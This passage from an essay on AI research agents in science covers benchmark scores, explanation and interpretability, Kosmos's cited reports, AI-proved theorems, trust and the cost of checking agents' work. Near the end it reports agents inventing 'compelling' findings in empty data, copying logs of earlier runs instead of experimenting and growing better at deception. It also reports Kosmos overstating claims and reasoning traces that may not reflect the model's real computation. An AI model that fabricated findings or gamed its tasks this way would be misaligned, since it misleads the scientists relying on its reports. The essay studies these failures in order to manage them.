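| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7 | 44.2 | 53.0 | 87.7 | 70.4 | 90.1 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5 | 66.5 | 72.1 | 69.1 | 67.9 | 85.2 |

Trying to refute hypotheses raised the score in three of the six comparisons, lowered it in two and made no difference in one. EpiCompass scored highest in all six. Yu and colleagues had adapted Popper to their own benchmarks, so its developers might have got better results from it. But the mixed results from refutation suggest that learning that a hypothesis has failed is of limited use to an agent with no better one to turn to.

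The team also examined the errors of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the physics problems. Claims that the agent's own data did not support fell from 25.1% of attempts to 19.8%, and failures to revise a belief after recognizing a conflict fell from 15.7% to 9.5%. Failures to explore widely enough fell only slightly, from 16.9% to 14.8%.

These results qualify the finding that scaffolds barely matter. Ríos-García and colleagues had compared two simple loops that did not keep track of beliefs. EpiCompass does, and it raised the physics scores of both Gemini models by about 15 points without any training. The choice of model still mattered at least as much, since the best model scored 19 points higher than the worst under EpiCompass. All three models are fairly small or fast, and a leading model might gain less. The method also needs hypotheses that a computer can run, which many questions in biology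 or medicine do not yet allow.

On a third benchmark, agents had to discover the laws of motion in simulated worlds and explain them in words. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, EpiCompass cut the error in the predicted motion to a tenth of the plain loop's, but the score for the written explanation fell from 0.54 to 0.51.

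## Obtaining explanations that scientists can understand

Better predictions do not always come with better explanations, as EpiCompass's results on the laws of motion showed. A request for an explanation is also ambiguous, because a scientist may want to know why the system acted as it did, what supports its claim, or why the phenomenon occurs.

Suppose an AI researcher adds hydrochloric acid to the waste water, heats the white solid, sees it dissolve and reports lead.

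| Question | A good answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the AI heat the tube? | It was comparing lead with silver, and only lead chloride dissolves in hot water |
| What supports the claim that the metal is lead? | The logged temperature, images from before and after heating, and a reference for the two solubilities |
| Why does lead chloride dissolve when heated? | Dissolving it absorbs heat, so a higher temperature favours it |

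A system can supply any one of these answers without the others. An agent might truthfully explain that it reported lead because lead came first on the list, which accounts for its behaviour but gives no reason to believe the result. A complete log could show that the solid dissolved in all five tubes without showing why. A language model could write a correct textbook explanation of solubility even if it never heated the tube in question.

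### Written reasoning

Most agents write out some reasoning before they act, so this trace is the obvious place to look for their reasons. The text can affect what the agent does, because it is part of the model's input for each new token. In a long calculation, for example, the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in later steps. If the model can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the trace probably contains much of the solution.

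However, the text may not match the computation behind an action. The model might choose silver first and then write a plausible argument for it. Asking the agent afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because the reply is also generated text, and the model may base it on what usually justifies such an action.

A tester can check whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning. For example, the tester could replace "the solid dissolved, so this is lead" with "the solid stayed, so this is silver" and let the model continue. If the model still answers lead, the original sentence did not decide the answer, which may have come directly from the observation earlier in the trace. If the answer changes to silver, the sentence affected the answer, at least in this case.

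Recent models also solve more hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a November study by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Written reasoning could therefore become less informative as models improve, which is another reason to base audits of a trace on actions and observations.

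### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the network itself. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained on astronomical data recorded from the Earth's point of view. When researchers separated the network's internal variables, they found coordinates centred on the Sun, in effect the same change of viewpoint that Copernicus made. Krenn and colleagues are cautious about such rediscoveries because the people who build the system already know what they hope to find and may unintentionally steer it there.

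A new finding is better evidence that the approach works, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, reported one in January 2026 with the biotechnology company Prima Mente. They examined a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood and found that it relied heavily on the fragments' lengths, which the companies regard as a new class of marker for the disease. They then built a simpler classifier based on fragment length and tested it on a separate group of patients, where fragment length still predicted the disease.

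That test was essential because looking inside a model reveals what the model uses, and a model can use something that has nothing to do with the disease. For instance, if a clinic had stored its patients' blood for longer than the healthy volunteers' blood, the longer storage might have broken up the patients' DNA. The finding answers the question about the system's behaviour and, with the second group of patients, part of the question about evidence. It does not explain why Alzheimer's would change the length of the fragments, which is a matter for further research.

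### Provenance in Kosmos's reports

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, is designed to show what supports every statement it makes. As Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kosmos*, a scientist gives it a dataset and a research goal. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks, which either analyse the data or search the literature. It adds summaries of the results to a shared, structured record, then uses the record to choose the next tasks. In a run of up to 12 hours, Kosmos executes an average of 42,000 lines of code and reads an average of 1,500 papers. It then writes up its discoveries, citing for each statement either a paper or the notebook containing the relevant analysis.

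Nobody could check all of that code and reading, but the links narrow the job to the rollouts behind each discovery. A typical discovery contains about 25 claims, based on eight or nine of the run's roughly 200 rollouts.

The team asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports, using their own analysis or literature search to confirm or refute each one. The experts found 79.4% of the statements supported, including 85.5% of those about data analysis and 82.1% of those from the literature, but only 57.9% of the interpretations that combined the two. These percentages imply that 11 of 19 interpretations were supported, so the underlying rate for interpretations could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

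A scientific conclusion usually needs several statements to be true at once. If a conclusion needs five, and errors are independent, then

P(all five are right) = 0.794⁵ ≈ 0.32

So even if four out of five statements in a report are correct, a conclusion that depends on five of them could still fail two times out of three. If all five are interpretations, the conclusion has only about a 6% chance of holding. Errors are probably not independent, however. Five statements based on the same mislabelled column of data would all be wrong together, and in other reports all five would be right. Such clustering makes the conclusion more likely to hold, though never more likely than any single statement it depends on.

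Provenance lets the reader find the statements on which the conclusion depends and check those first. But the 79.4% figure does not measure whether the citations support the statements, because the experts judged whether each statement was correct without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. A correct statement could still link to an irrelevant notebook. Testing the links would require a second group of reviewers to open each one.

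One of Kosmos's successes illustrates why a fully documented interpretation can still go too far. Researchers had found that cooling the brains of mice protects them from injury, and they gave Kosmos measurements of chemicals in those brains. Kosmos found that the building blocks of molecules called nucleotides had become scarcer, while the nucleotides themselves had become more plentiful. It concluded that the cells were recycling old material. This matched the researchers' unpublished analysis almost exactly.

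Kosmos then tried to show that the cells were not making nucleotides from scratch. It found no strong relationship between the raw materials for new nucleotides and the finished products. But the data showed only how much of each chemical was present, not how fast the cells were making or using it, just as the water level in a bath does not show how fast the tap is running if the drain is open. Although every number behind the claim had a source, Mitchener and colleagues say that the conclusion cannot be considered definitive.

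They also report that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims, treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable, and invent measures that are sound but hard to interpret. No automated method can yet reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and significant, so experts must still spend considerable time evaluating its reports.

### What it means to understand a phenomenon

Krenn and Champion's imaginary oracle is never wrong, so it would give a chemist excellent evidence about any reaction. But the chemist would have to consult it again for every new reaction, and would not know which reactions were worth asking about. Krenn and colleagues had described the same oracle in 2022, and considered AlphaFold one for protein structures. AlphaFold was very useful, but it did not by itself give biologists a principle they could apply elsewhere.

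Philosophers long disagreed about whether the missing element mattered. Carl Hempel, who did much to clarify what a scientific explanation is, considered understanding a mere psychological by-product of science. The physicist Lord Kelvin thought that he understood something if he could make a mechanical model of it, and Erwin Schrödinger emphasized visualization. In 2005 the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks treated models and pictures as tools for understanding and proposed two linked criteria for understanding itself:

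- Scientists can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it.
- A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation.

For example, a chemist who knows that dissolving lead chloride absorbs heat can predict that crystals will reappear when the solution cools. The chemist doesn't need to calculate how many grams will form. Someone who has only memorized that lead chloride dissolves in hot water might not predict this.

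The phrase "in a given context" means that intelligibility depends on the audience. A theory may be intelligible only to specialists in quantum optics. The criteria also concern what someone can do rather than a feeling of insight, so in principle they apply to machines. In practice, "without exact calculation" is hard to apply to a computer, because everything it does is calculation.

Krenn and colleagues therefore turned the criteria into a test of teaching. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory and its characteristic consequences to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately about a range of non-trivial situations. In the chemistry example, the referee might ask what will happen if the tube cools, or if the chemist adds more water. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations, the teacher counts as having scientific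 understanding.

The test does not establish that the theory is true. Krenn and colleagues deliberately leave that question aside, because a false theory can still bring understanding, as Newton's theory of gravity arguably does. The test also needs people for every trial, and Krenn and Champion concede that it cannot work on a large scale. And a machine that understands the theory could still fail because it teaches badly. Krenn and colleagues believed that a machine that truly understands something will always be able to convey it, even if the subject is far beyond present human knowledge. By 2026 Krenn and Champion were less sure. They suggest that people rely on simple models because human memory and speed are limited, and that an advanced system might form models that people can never fully grasp.

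AI systems can already propose explanations that scientists can understand. One system, Kosmos, investigated why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region, are among the first to suffer in Alzheimer's disease. It found that the genes for flippases, proteins that keep a particular fat on the inner side of the cell membrane, were less active in ageing mice. When this fat reaches the outer side, it acts as an "eat-me" signal to the brain's immune cells. Kosmos proposed that the neurons lose their flippases with age and display this signal, and that immune cells then remove them.

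The explanation is simple enough that a biologist can work out its consequences without a computer. Restoring the flippases should protect the neurons, and so should blocking the signal. The same pattern appeared in an independent set of mouse data, though more weakly, and in data from people with early signs of the disease. These data cover only gene activity, so they do not show that immune cells remove neurons because of the signal, and an experiment could still prove the explanation wrong.

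### Theseus and the unexplained detectors

Krenn's own work shows that the form of a solution can determine whether people understand it. Physicists usually spent weeks trying to understand the quantum-optics designs his programs produced. To spare them that work, he and his colleagues drew on de Regt's ideas to build Theseus, an algorithm introduced in 2021. It represents each design as a graph, a drawing of points joined by lines, and removes whatever the design does not need.

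Each point represents a path that ends in a detector. Each line represents a source that can send a pair of photons (particles of light) down the two paths it connects, and the line's colour represents a property of those photons. All the detectors register a photon together only if the active sources supply exactly one photon to each path. On the drawing, this corresponds to a set of lines that touches every point exactly once. Each such set adds one term to the quantum state that the experiment produces.

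In an experiment with four photon paths, A, B, C and D, red lines from A to B and from C to D give a term in which all four photons are red. Blue lines from A to C and from B to D give a term in which all four are blue. The experiment combines both possibilities and the photons are entangled, so measuring the colour of one reveals the colour of the rest. Green lines from A to D and from B to C would add a third possibility. A fourth colour does not fit, because four paths can be paired in only three ways, and reusing a pairing would also produce terms with mixed colours. A physicist can see this without calculating a quantum state, as de Regt and Dieks require for understanding.

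Scientists have generalized from the graphs. Theseus found a way to produce heralded entanglement, in which a separate detector signals that two photons are entangled without disturbing them. Each photon in this design had two possible values. Krenn and Champion report that the team immediately recognized the structure that made the design work and extended it to photons with many possible values, which may be useful in future quantum networks.

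Theseus supplied a design in a form people could use, but it was people who understood it and connected it to quantum theory. Krenn and colleagues call a machine in this role a "resource of inspiration". They distinguish it from an "agent of understanding", which could generalize for itself, and in 2022 they knew of no machine that had become one.

In a later project, Krenn and the physicists Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari had less success understanding an AI system's designs. The designs were for detectors of gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that come from events such as colliding black holes. Hundreds of researchers had spent 20 to 30 years refining the existing designs. The AI system found more than a dozen new ones that should be more sensitive in theory, which the team can confirm with independent software and even by hand. But after half a year of analysis, they still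 could not say why the designs work.

Krenn and Champion doubt that examining an AI's internal workings is the best response, since people learn from one another by talking, not by inspecting each other's neurons. They propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain solutions, including those of other systems, answer questions, draw diagrams, run simulations and set exercises to check what the student has understood. As of early 2026, they had seen no practical effort to build one.

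A general-purpose model can already do some of this work. When the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz struggled with an AI-written proof in October 2026, she asked OpenAI's model Astra to state what one component of the proof achieved. Astra did so by combining claims scattered across the paper, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). But *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that nobody can gain a deep understanding passively, however good the instruction, because people have to question ideas and reconstruct them for themselves.

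### The Aaronson–Ambainis proof

The difference between having support for a claim and understanding it is now clearest in mathematics. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. The proof checker Lean accepted it.

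The conjecture concerns how much of its input a computer has to read to answer a yes-or-no question when the input is a long string of random zeros and ones. An ordinary computer reads one bit at a time, while a quantum computer can spread each read over many positions. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether this could ever let the quantum computer answer with exponentially fewer reads.

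Earlier work had shown that after *T* looks, the quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, with a degree of at most 2*T*. PSI gives a small example of a polynomial with four bits:

*f*(*x*) = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

The influence of a bit is the squared change in *f* when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. Flipping *x*₄ always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of each of the other bits is 0.02 or less. A computer estimating *f* should therefore read *x*₄ first. Reading this one bit of the four reduces the variance of *f* over random inputs from 0.0725 to 0.01, or by 86%.

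Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that, for any polynomial of degree *d* that stays between 0 and 1 and has variance *v*, at least one bit has an influence of at least some fixed power of *v*/*d*, however long the string. If they are right, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one by repeatedly reading an influential bit and substituting its value into the polynomial until almost no uncertainty is left. For most inputs, the number of bits it needs to read grows as a power of *T*, not exponentially.

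This last argument is easy to follow, and Aaronson and Ambainis had worked it out long before anyone could prove the conjecture. The new proof supplies the missing step and is much harder to understand. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he had not yet understood the proof. He believed it because Lean had accepted it and human experts had gone through it. Four of these experts, who had proved a special case in August, wrote an exposition for other specialists. They told PSI that the proof brings several lines of work together "in a rather magical way".

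So in early November the proof was certain and a few people understood it, but Aaronson, one of the two people who had posed the problem, did not. He still understood the theorem very well in de Regt and Dieks's sense, because he could see its consequences at once. A Lean certificate does not prevent people from misreading what a theorem implies. When a computer scientist announced on social media that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead, Aaronson replied that the theorem excludes only a type of speedup that most researchers had never expected. The quantum method for factoring large numbers is unaffected because it exploits a repeating pattern, which a random string lacks. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, adds that the theorem limits how often a computer reads its input, not how long the whole computation takes.

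The same conjecture also shows why a readable proof is not enough. In 2019 two mathematicians released a 19-page proof that Aaronson called "very approachable and clear" in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, but it turned out to be wrong.

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which conveys ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very long logical proof without first understanding some of the ideas that made the theorem true. AI has removed that link. OpenAI's October collection contained 372 results, some with Lean certificates. It included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, on which Moshkovitz had worked for much of her career. The day after the release, Aaronson thought that almost none of the results had been understood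 by anyone. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, and thought that it relied on earlier work with no explanation of why known obstacles did not apply.

### Whether to accept results that nobody understands

The first argument for acceptance is that a theorem is useful as soon as it is known to be true. Researchers looking for quantum speedups now have a firm reason to concentrate on problems with structure, whether or not they follow the proof. Most scientists already rely on results they have never checked, as Aaronson did when he trusted the experts on his own conjecture. Doctors, too, often use treatments before anyone knows how they work, as they did with aspirin for some seventy years.

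People can also come to understand a result later, and a correct proof makes this easier. Anyone who studies the Aaronson–Ambainis proof knows that it contains no fatal error, whereas readers of the 2019 paper had no such assurance. People may also learn a great deal from AI-generated results. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, says that AI systems are already producing "beautiful new ideas", not just impressive calculations. If people rejected results until they understood them, they would ignore some of the best material they could study.

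Critics reply that an answer without an explanation is worth much less than it seems. Cohn argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack understanding cannot work out what they need to know and rarely ask the question whose answer would help them most. His example is Shinichi Mochizuki, who published what he says is a proof of a famous conjecture about whole numbers. Other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully, and even if it is valid, it has had little of the impact one would hope for. In Cohn's view, an impenetrable solution "is barely progress at all".

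De Toffoli and Duede likewise consider OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations an answer but not yet a solution. They point out that the Clay Mathematics Institute wanted a proof because proofs give "not only certitude, but also understanding".

The Mochizuki example is weaker than it appears, because mathematicians also doubt whether that proof is correct. A Lean certificate removes this doubt, so people could at least build on the theorem. Cohn's argument is more convincing about methods. Mathematicians often value a proof because its technique solves other problems, and they cannot reuse a technique they do not understand. An AI might reuse it for them, but then they would depend on the AI for the next step too.

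The backlog could grow quickly. If each of OpenAI's 372 results needed four specialists for three weeks, explaining them all would take about 90 years of one person's working time. A few thousand mathematicians could manage that, but AI systems can produce the next collection long before they finish. A single proof can also be very long. The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November, and *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish, and would still have to work out the main ideas.

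Mathematicians also have little incentive to do this work. Cohn notes that they get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, even if they understand it better than its discoverer, though he expects this to change. At least one leading conference now requires authors to explain what they submit. In *Math 2.0*, an October 2026 talk, Tao argues that mathematicians used to treat solving problems as a good proxy for their longer-term goals because proofs were scarce. He thinks pursuing solutions alone does harm now that proofs are abundant.

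It is reasonable to accept a checked theorem as true and still regard the problem as unfinished. Doing the same is riskier in the natural sciences, where no program can certify that a claim about the world is correct. For example, simulations show that the new gravitational-wave detector designs would be more sensitive in simulated conditions, but a real detector has imperfect mirrors and stray vibrations. A physicist who understood why a design worked could say which imperfections would ruin it. Without that knowledge, the team would have to simulate every flaw they could think of, and might discover one they had missed only after building the detector.

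## Deciding how far to trust the AI and what to delegate

A scientist who cannot follow a result, or has no time to check it, must decide how far to rely on its source. If the source is a pH meter, a chemist can test it in solutions of known acidity and record the error. If the source is a colleague, the chemist needs to know something about their honesty and aims as well as their error rate, because a colleague might hide a failed run or own shares in the company whose waste water they are testing.

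Philosophers often call a chemist's attitude to a meter reliance and reserve the word "trust" for people, though they disagree about what trust adds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains Annette Baier's influential view that trusting people means counting on their goodwill. A drifting meter gives a chemist bad data, but a colleague who hid a failed run also gives her a reason to doubt everything else that colleague has reported.

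### Trust among scientists

Scientists cannot avoid depending on one another, as the philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). His main example is a physics paper about short-lived "charmed" particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then examined more than two million pictures to find 47 relevant events. Many of the paper's 99 authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

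Hardwig describes such dependence as a chain. A has evidence for a statement *p*, while B has only good grounds for thinking that A has it, such as knowing that A is well trained and has no motive to lie. These grounds are reasons to believe A, but they are not evidence for *p*, so the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or only the community has the knowledge. According to *Contextual Trust* (2023), he went further in a 1991 paper, arguing that modern knowledge is founded on trust and that this trust is "blind".

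He also noticed that an expert's bias or bad faith matters more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument directly. The same is true of AI. A mathematician with a proof checker doesn't need to care whether the AI that wrote a proof is honest, but a hospital manager reading an AI's summary of drug trials should care a great deal.

### Instrument or expert

*Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) asks whether scientists can believe a deep-learning model for the same reasons they believe an instrument or an expert. It considers four possible grounds for belief and finds that none fits deep-learning models.

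| Ground for belief | Where it works | Why it fails for a deep-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Past success | A process that has kept giving accurate results | Real cases can differ from the test data, and models with equal test scores can behave very differently in use |
| A physical process | Galileo could rely on his telescopes before anyone fully understood how lenses magnify | The output is a calculation from the input, with no direct causal link to the thing it describes |
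| Known principles | A simulation solves known equations by well-understood methods | Nobody can state the rules the model has learned or the conditions under which they fail |
| An expert's reasons | A physicist accepts a theorem because mathematicians have checked the proof | Nobody can evaluate the model's reasons, if it has any |

Duede thinks scientists need a new kind of justification for believing these models, one that may come from studying the models by observation and experiment. He does not conclude that scientists are wrong to believe them.

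Duede was writing about models that output only a prediction. Agents leave much more for other people to inspect. If anyone can run an agent's code on the original data and get the reported number, people can trust the number on the basis of the code. Duede accepts that a model's opacity does not matter when people can verify its output independently. His objection still applies to decisions that leave little to verify, such as an agent's judgement that a hypothesis is not worth pursuing.

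Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that trust is possible only between agents who can take responsibility for their actions, and that AI cannot. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, also denies that AI can take responsibility. On Koskinen's view, people can only rely on an AI, and they do so blindly because they cannot see how it works. One possible reply is that the trust belongs with the people who tested the system. Patients take drugs they do not understand because competent people have run trials. Scientists could likewise rely on an opaque model if researchers they trust had measured how often it fails at the task.

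This reply works if the error rate is stable, but an agent's error rate may not be. A pH meter gives the same reading whatever the chemist hopes to see. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked agents for a "compelling" finding in data that contained none, the agents reported one more than half the time. Some of the agents that Rowstron and Chadha tested looked for the logs of earlier runs instead of doing their own experiments. *Symposium* (2026), which proposes permanent records of what agents do, warns that agents are also becoming better at deception. An agent's error rate can therefore depend on what someone asked for and how they will judge the work, so its honesty and aims matter when deciding how far to trust it, even if it has no goodwill.

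A laboratory can allow for this by measuring the agent's error rate on the laboratory's own tasks, in its usual wording, with some cases where there is nothing to find. It also needs enough cases. An agent that is wrong 10% of the time has only a 4% chance of completing 30 tasks without a mistake, but one that is wrong 5% of the time has a 21% chance. Thirty clean results are therefore good evidence against a 10% error rate but only weak evidence against a 5% rate.

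### Whether an AI can share the purpose of science

A colleague who cares why the laboratory is testing the waste water will mention the lead in it even if asked only about silver. Some critics doubt that an AI can share the purpose of research in this way.

An AI agent that heats a tube and reads the result gains an observation that was in nobody's dataset, as the robot Adam did with its yeast. In *Should We Expect AI to 'Do' Science?*, Buccella (2026) argues that AI models do not learn directly from the world, because people have to describe it for them by building their datasets. AlphaFold, for instance, did depend on protein structures that scientists had already worked out, but this shows only that AI depends on earlier human work, as chemistry students also do.

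Buccella also argues that science is a social enterprise, in which scientists create knowledge through skilled practice, debate and agreed standards that social and political values help to shape. In Buccella's view, the authority of science depends on shared human goals and experiences, and full automation would turn it into "a caricature of itself". This fairly describes how science developed, but it does not follow that only humans can do science, just as the human origins of arithmetic do not prevent a calculator from adding correctly.

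In *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) emphasizes whose interests science serves. People have traditionally understood science as something that humans conceive, conduct and evaluate, and that puts human interests above those of other beings. Hosseini adds that science improves human health only when it is aligned with human values, and that people don't agree on those values or know how to turn them into algorithms.

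One can reply that the aims of science can be stated without mentioning humans. On the standard philosophical definition, which Hardwig sets out, someone knows a statement if it is true, they believe it, and they have good reasons to believe it. This definition doesn't refer to human interests, and lead chloride dissolves in hot water regardless of who investigates it. If science aims at knowledge in this sense, a machine could contribute to it, and people could judge the machine's results by the same tests as anyone else's.

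The reply is convincing about what makes a result correct. But it does not explain how a scientist should choose which truths to look for, since a fact about flask colour is as true as a fact about lead. It also leaves open how much evidence is enough. A chemist should demand stronger evidence that water is free of lead before someone releases it into a river than before a student writes up a class exercise, because the first mistake could poison people. The chemist cannot set that threshold from chemistry alone. Buccella and Hosseini are therefore more persuasive about priorities and standards of evidence than about whether a machine can discover anything.

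King similarly thinks AI scientists should inform public decisions but should not determine on their own which scientific objectives humanity pursues. He wants the communities affected by research to help choose its objectives. He also warns that private companies might direct the most capable systems towards profitable products and away from neglected diseases, in which case an AI could do what its owner wants and still fail the public.

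For everyday work, a laboratory can test whether an agent acts on the purpose of a task when the instructions are incomplete. It could ask the agent to identify the white solid in a water sample that also has lead in the liquid, and see whether the report mentions the lead. Passing would not prove that the agent cares whether people's drinking water is safe, but an agent that regularly failed would need much narrower tasks and closer supervision.

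Hosseini also doubts that science needs autonomous AI. Claims that it saves money often leave out the cost of human oversight and of redoing faulty work, and its opacity makes it harder to explain to the public how a result came about. He would prefer "AI in the loop", in which people do the science and AI helps to verify and strengthen it. The point about hidden costs is a good one, and anyone deciding what to delegate should count them. His answer to the claim that AI could help with climate change is weaker. He says people already have enough data and action plans to know what to do, which may be true of policy, but better batteries still require research. The article appeared in June 2026, before autonomous systems had solved several famous problems in mathematics. It is now hard to argue that mathematicians have no use for such systems, even if they would like clearer proofs.

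In *Agentic research is oxymoronic*, Hogg (2026) objects that agents remove the need for humans to interpret results and predicts that agents will cause substantial distrust of the scientific literature. Whether scientists stop interpreting results is partly an empirical question, and several recent studies of how they use AI are relevant to it.

### What scientists say they want

In November 2026, Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* reported on interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Many said AI agents appealed to them first for time-consuming work, such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting experimental procedures and repetitive administration. They hoped to spend the time they saved on fieldwork, mentoring or developing new ideas.

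Ai2 identified five dimensions of trust from the scientists' answers. They wanted to be able to check the work (validation), protect sensitive information (privacy), recognize bias (objectivity), know who stands behind a finding (accountability) and see how the system reached it (transparency). Testing an agent like an instrument can help with validation and objectivity. But a low error rate is not enough to make an agent acceptable, because privacy and accountability would still matter if it never made a mistake.

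The scientists disagreed about which tasks to delegate to AI. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* reports that one biologist declined to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but worried about confidentiality and fairness if AI were used to review other people's unpublished work. A political scientist feared that limits on what AI systems may discuss could obstruct research on political violence.

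Several researchers worried about losing expertise. An early-career biologist was limiting their AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach future students. Another researcher asked whether a correct result was enough if the person responsible had learned nothing from producing it. Automating a familiar procedure may simply save an experienced scientist time, but a trainee may need to do it by hand to learn it. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* raises the same concern about training and suggests that institutions may need specialists in validating AI work.

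Seventeen interviews can show what kinds of concerns scientists have and why. If one scientist in ten held a view, a random group of 17 would have an 83% chance of including at least one who held it. But the interviews can't show how common a view is. If nine of 17 randomly chosen scientists held it, the true share could plausibly be from 28% to 77%. The scientists interviewed were also not a random sample, because they all worked in the United States and belonged to a network from an earlier Ai2 survey. Ai2, which makes AI tools for scientists, calls the study exploratory.

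A much larger survey measured how scientists use AI, but not which tasks they would refuse to delegate to it. In September 2026, *AI in Science: Early Insights*, by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, reported answers from more than 600 scientists. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported spending substantial time verifying its output, a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and a shift towards safer questions. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, points out that AI is helping less in the laboratory.

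With 600 people, the margin of error from chance alone is only about four percentage points. However, the scientists estimated their own savings, and many of the study's authors work for Google, which sells AI models. The survey supports the Ai2 interviews on the burden of checking, but it does not test whether most scientists share the five dimensions of trust.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined what scientists did as well as what they said. It covered more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and they did so more often when the task required more expertise. This is some evidence against Hogg's fear that people will stop interpreting results, although about two-thirds of requests had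 no follow-up in the chat. Some of those answers may have needed none, and scientists may have checked others elsewhere. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, so the biologist who refused to do this may be in a minority, at least among people who signed up for such a plan.

### What a check is worth

Zenil and colleagues, in a version of their review accepted in January 2026, argue for "graded autonomy", in which AI systems run the research cycle at machine speed but stay tied to human priorities and to mechanisms that people can verify. In practice, a laboratory can decide how much autonomy to give an agent by asking how easily it can catch the agent's errors and how much harm a missed one would do.

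| | A missed error costs little | A missed error costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors are cheap to catch** | Let the agent run, and check samples of its work | Let the agent run, but check every result before anyone relies on it |
| **Errors are expensive to catch** | Treat its results as leads | Let the agent make proposals, and leave decisions and actions to people |

A simple calculation shows how much checking is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's work contains a serious error, *q* the share of such errors that a check catches, and *L* the number of hours lost if nobody notices. On average, the check saves

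*p* × *q* × *L*

hours. Suppose the chance of error is 20%, the check catches 70% of errors, and each missed error costs 100 hours. The check then saves 0.2 × 0.7 × 100 = 14 hours on average, so it is worth doing if it takes less than that. Without it, errors cost an average of 20 hours per task, and with it they cost 6.

The 14 hours is an upper limit, because it assumes that a caught error costs nothing to fix and that the check never raises a false alarm. If fixing an error takes *r* hours, and the check wrongly flags a share *f* of sound results, each of which takes *a* hours to clear, the limit becomes

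*p* × *q* × (*L* − *r*) − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *a*

If an error takes 10 hours to fix, 30% of sound results trigger false alarms, and each false alarm takes 5 hours to clear, this is 12.6 − 1.2 = 11.4 hours.

A second check is worth less than the first. In the simple version of the example, about 7% of the work that passes the first check still contains an error, so another check of the same quality is worth spending up to 4.9 hours on. It is worth less if the two checks are not independent. For example, two people who read the agent's summary but never open the data will tend to miss the same errors.

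The laboratory also has to compare delegation with doing the work itself. Suppose a scientist would need 30 hours for the task and would make a serious error 2% of the time. If a missed error wastes 100 hours, the scientist's own work takes 32 hours on average, including time lost to errors. Delegating it with an eight-hour check takes 8 + 6 = 14 hours, before any repairs. If a missed error wastes 1,000 hours, the scientist's work takes 50 hours and delegation takes 68. So an agent can be worth using for one project but not for another, even if the task and the error rate are the same.

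The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, a Harvard handbook, advises more careful review as agents become more capable and autonomous. Better agents make fewer errors, but the advice makes sense if people also leave them alone for longer, because an agent that works unattended for a week can build many later steps on one mistake. If *p* falls to 5% and the loss stays at 100 hours, the same check is worth only 3.5 hours. If the loss rises to 600 hours, the check is worth 21.

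The handbook also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust fluent output too readily, which lowers *q*. A loss of expertise would also lower it. If a laboratory's younger scientists had never learned to do the analysis themselves and caught only 40% of errors, the average loss after checking would double from 6 hours to 12. Training people to work without AI therefore also improves later checks, a benefit that a laboratory will overlook if it counts only the hours an agent saves this month.

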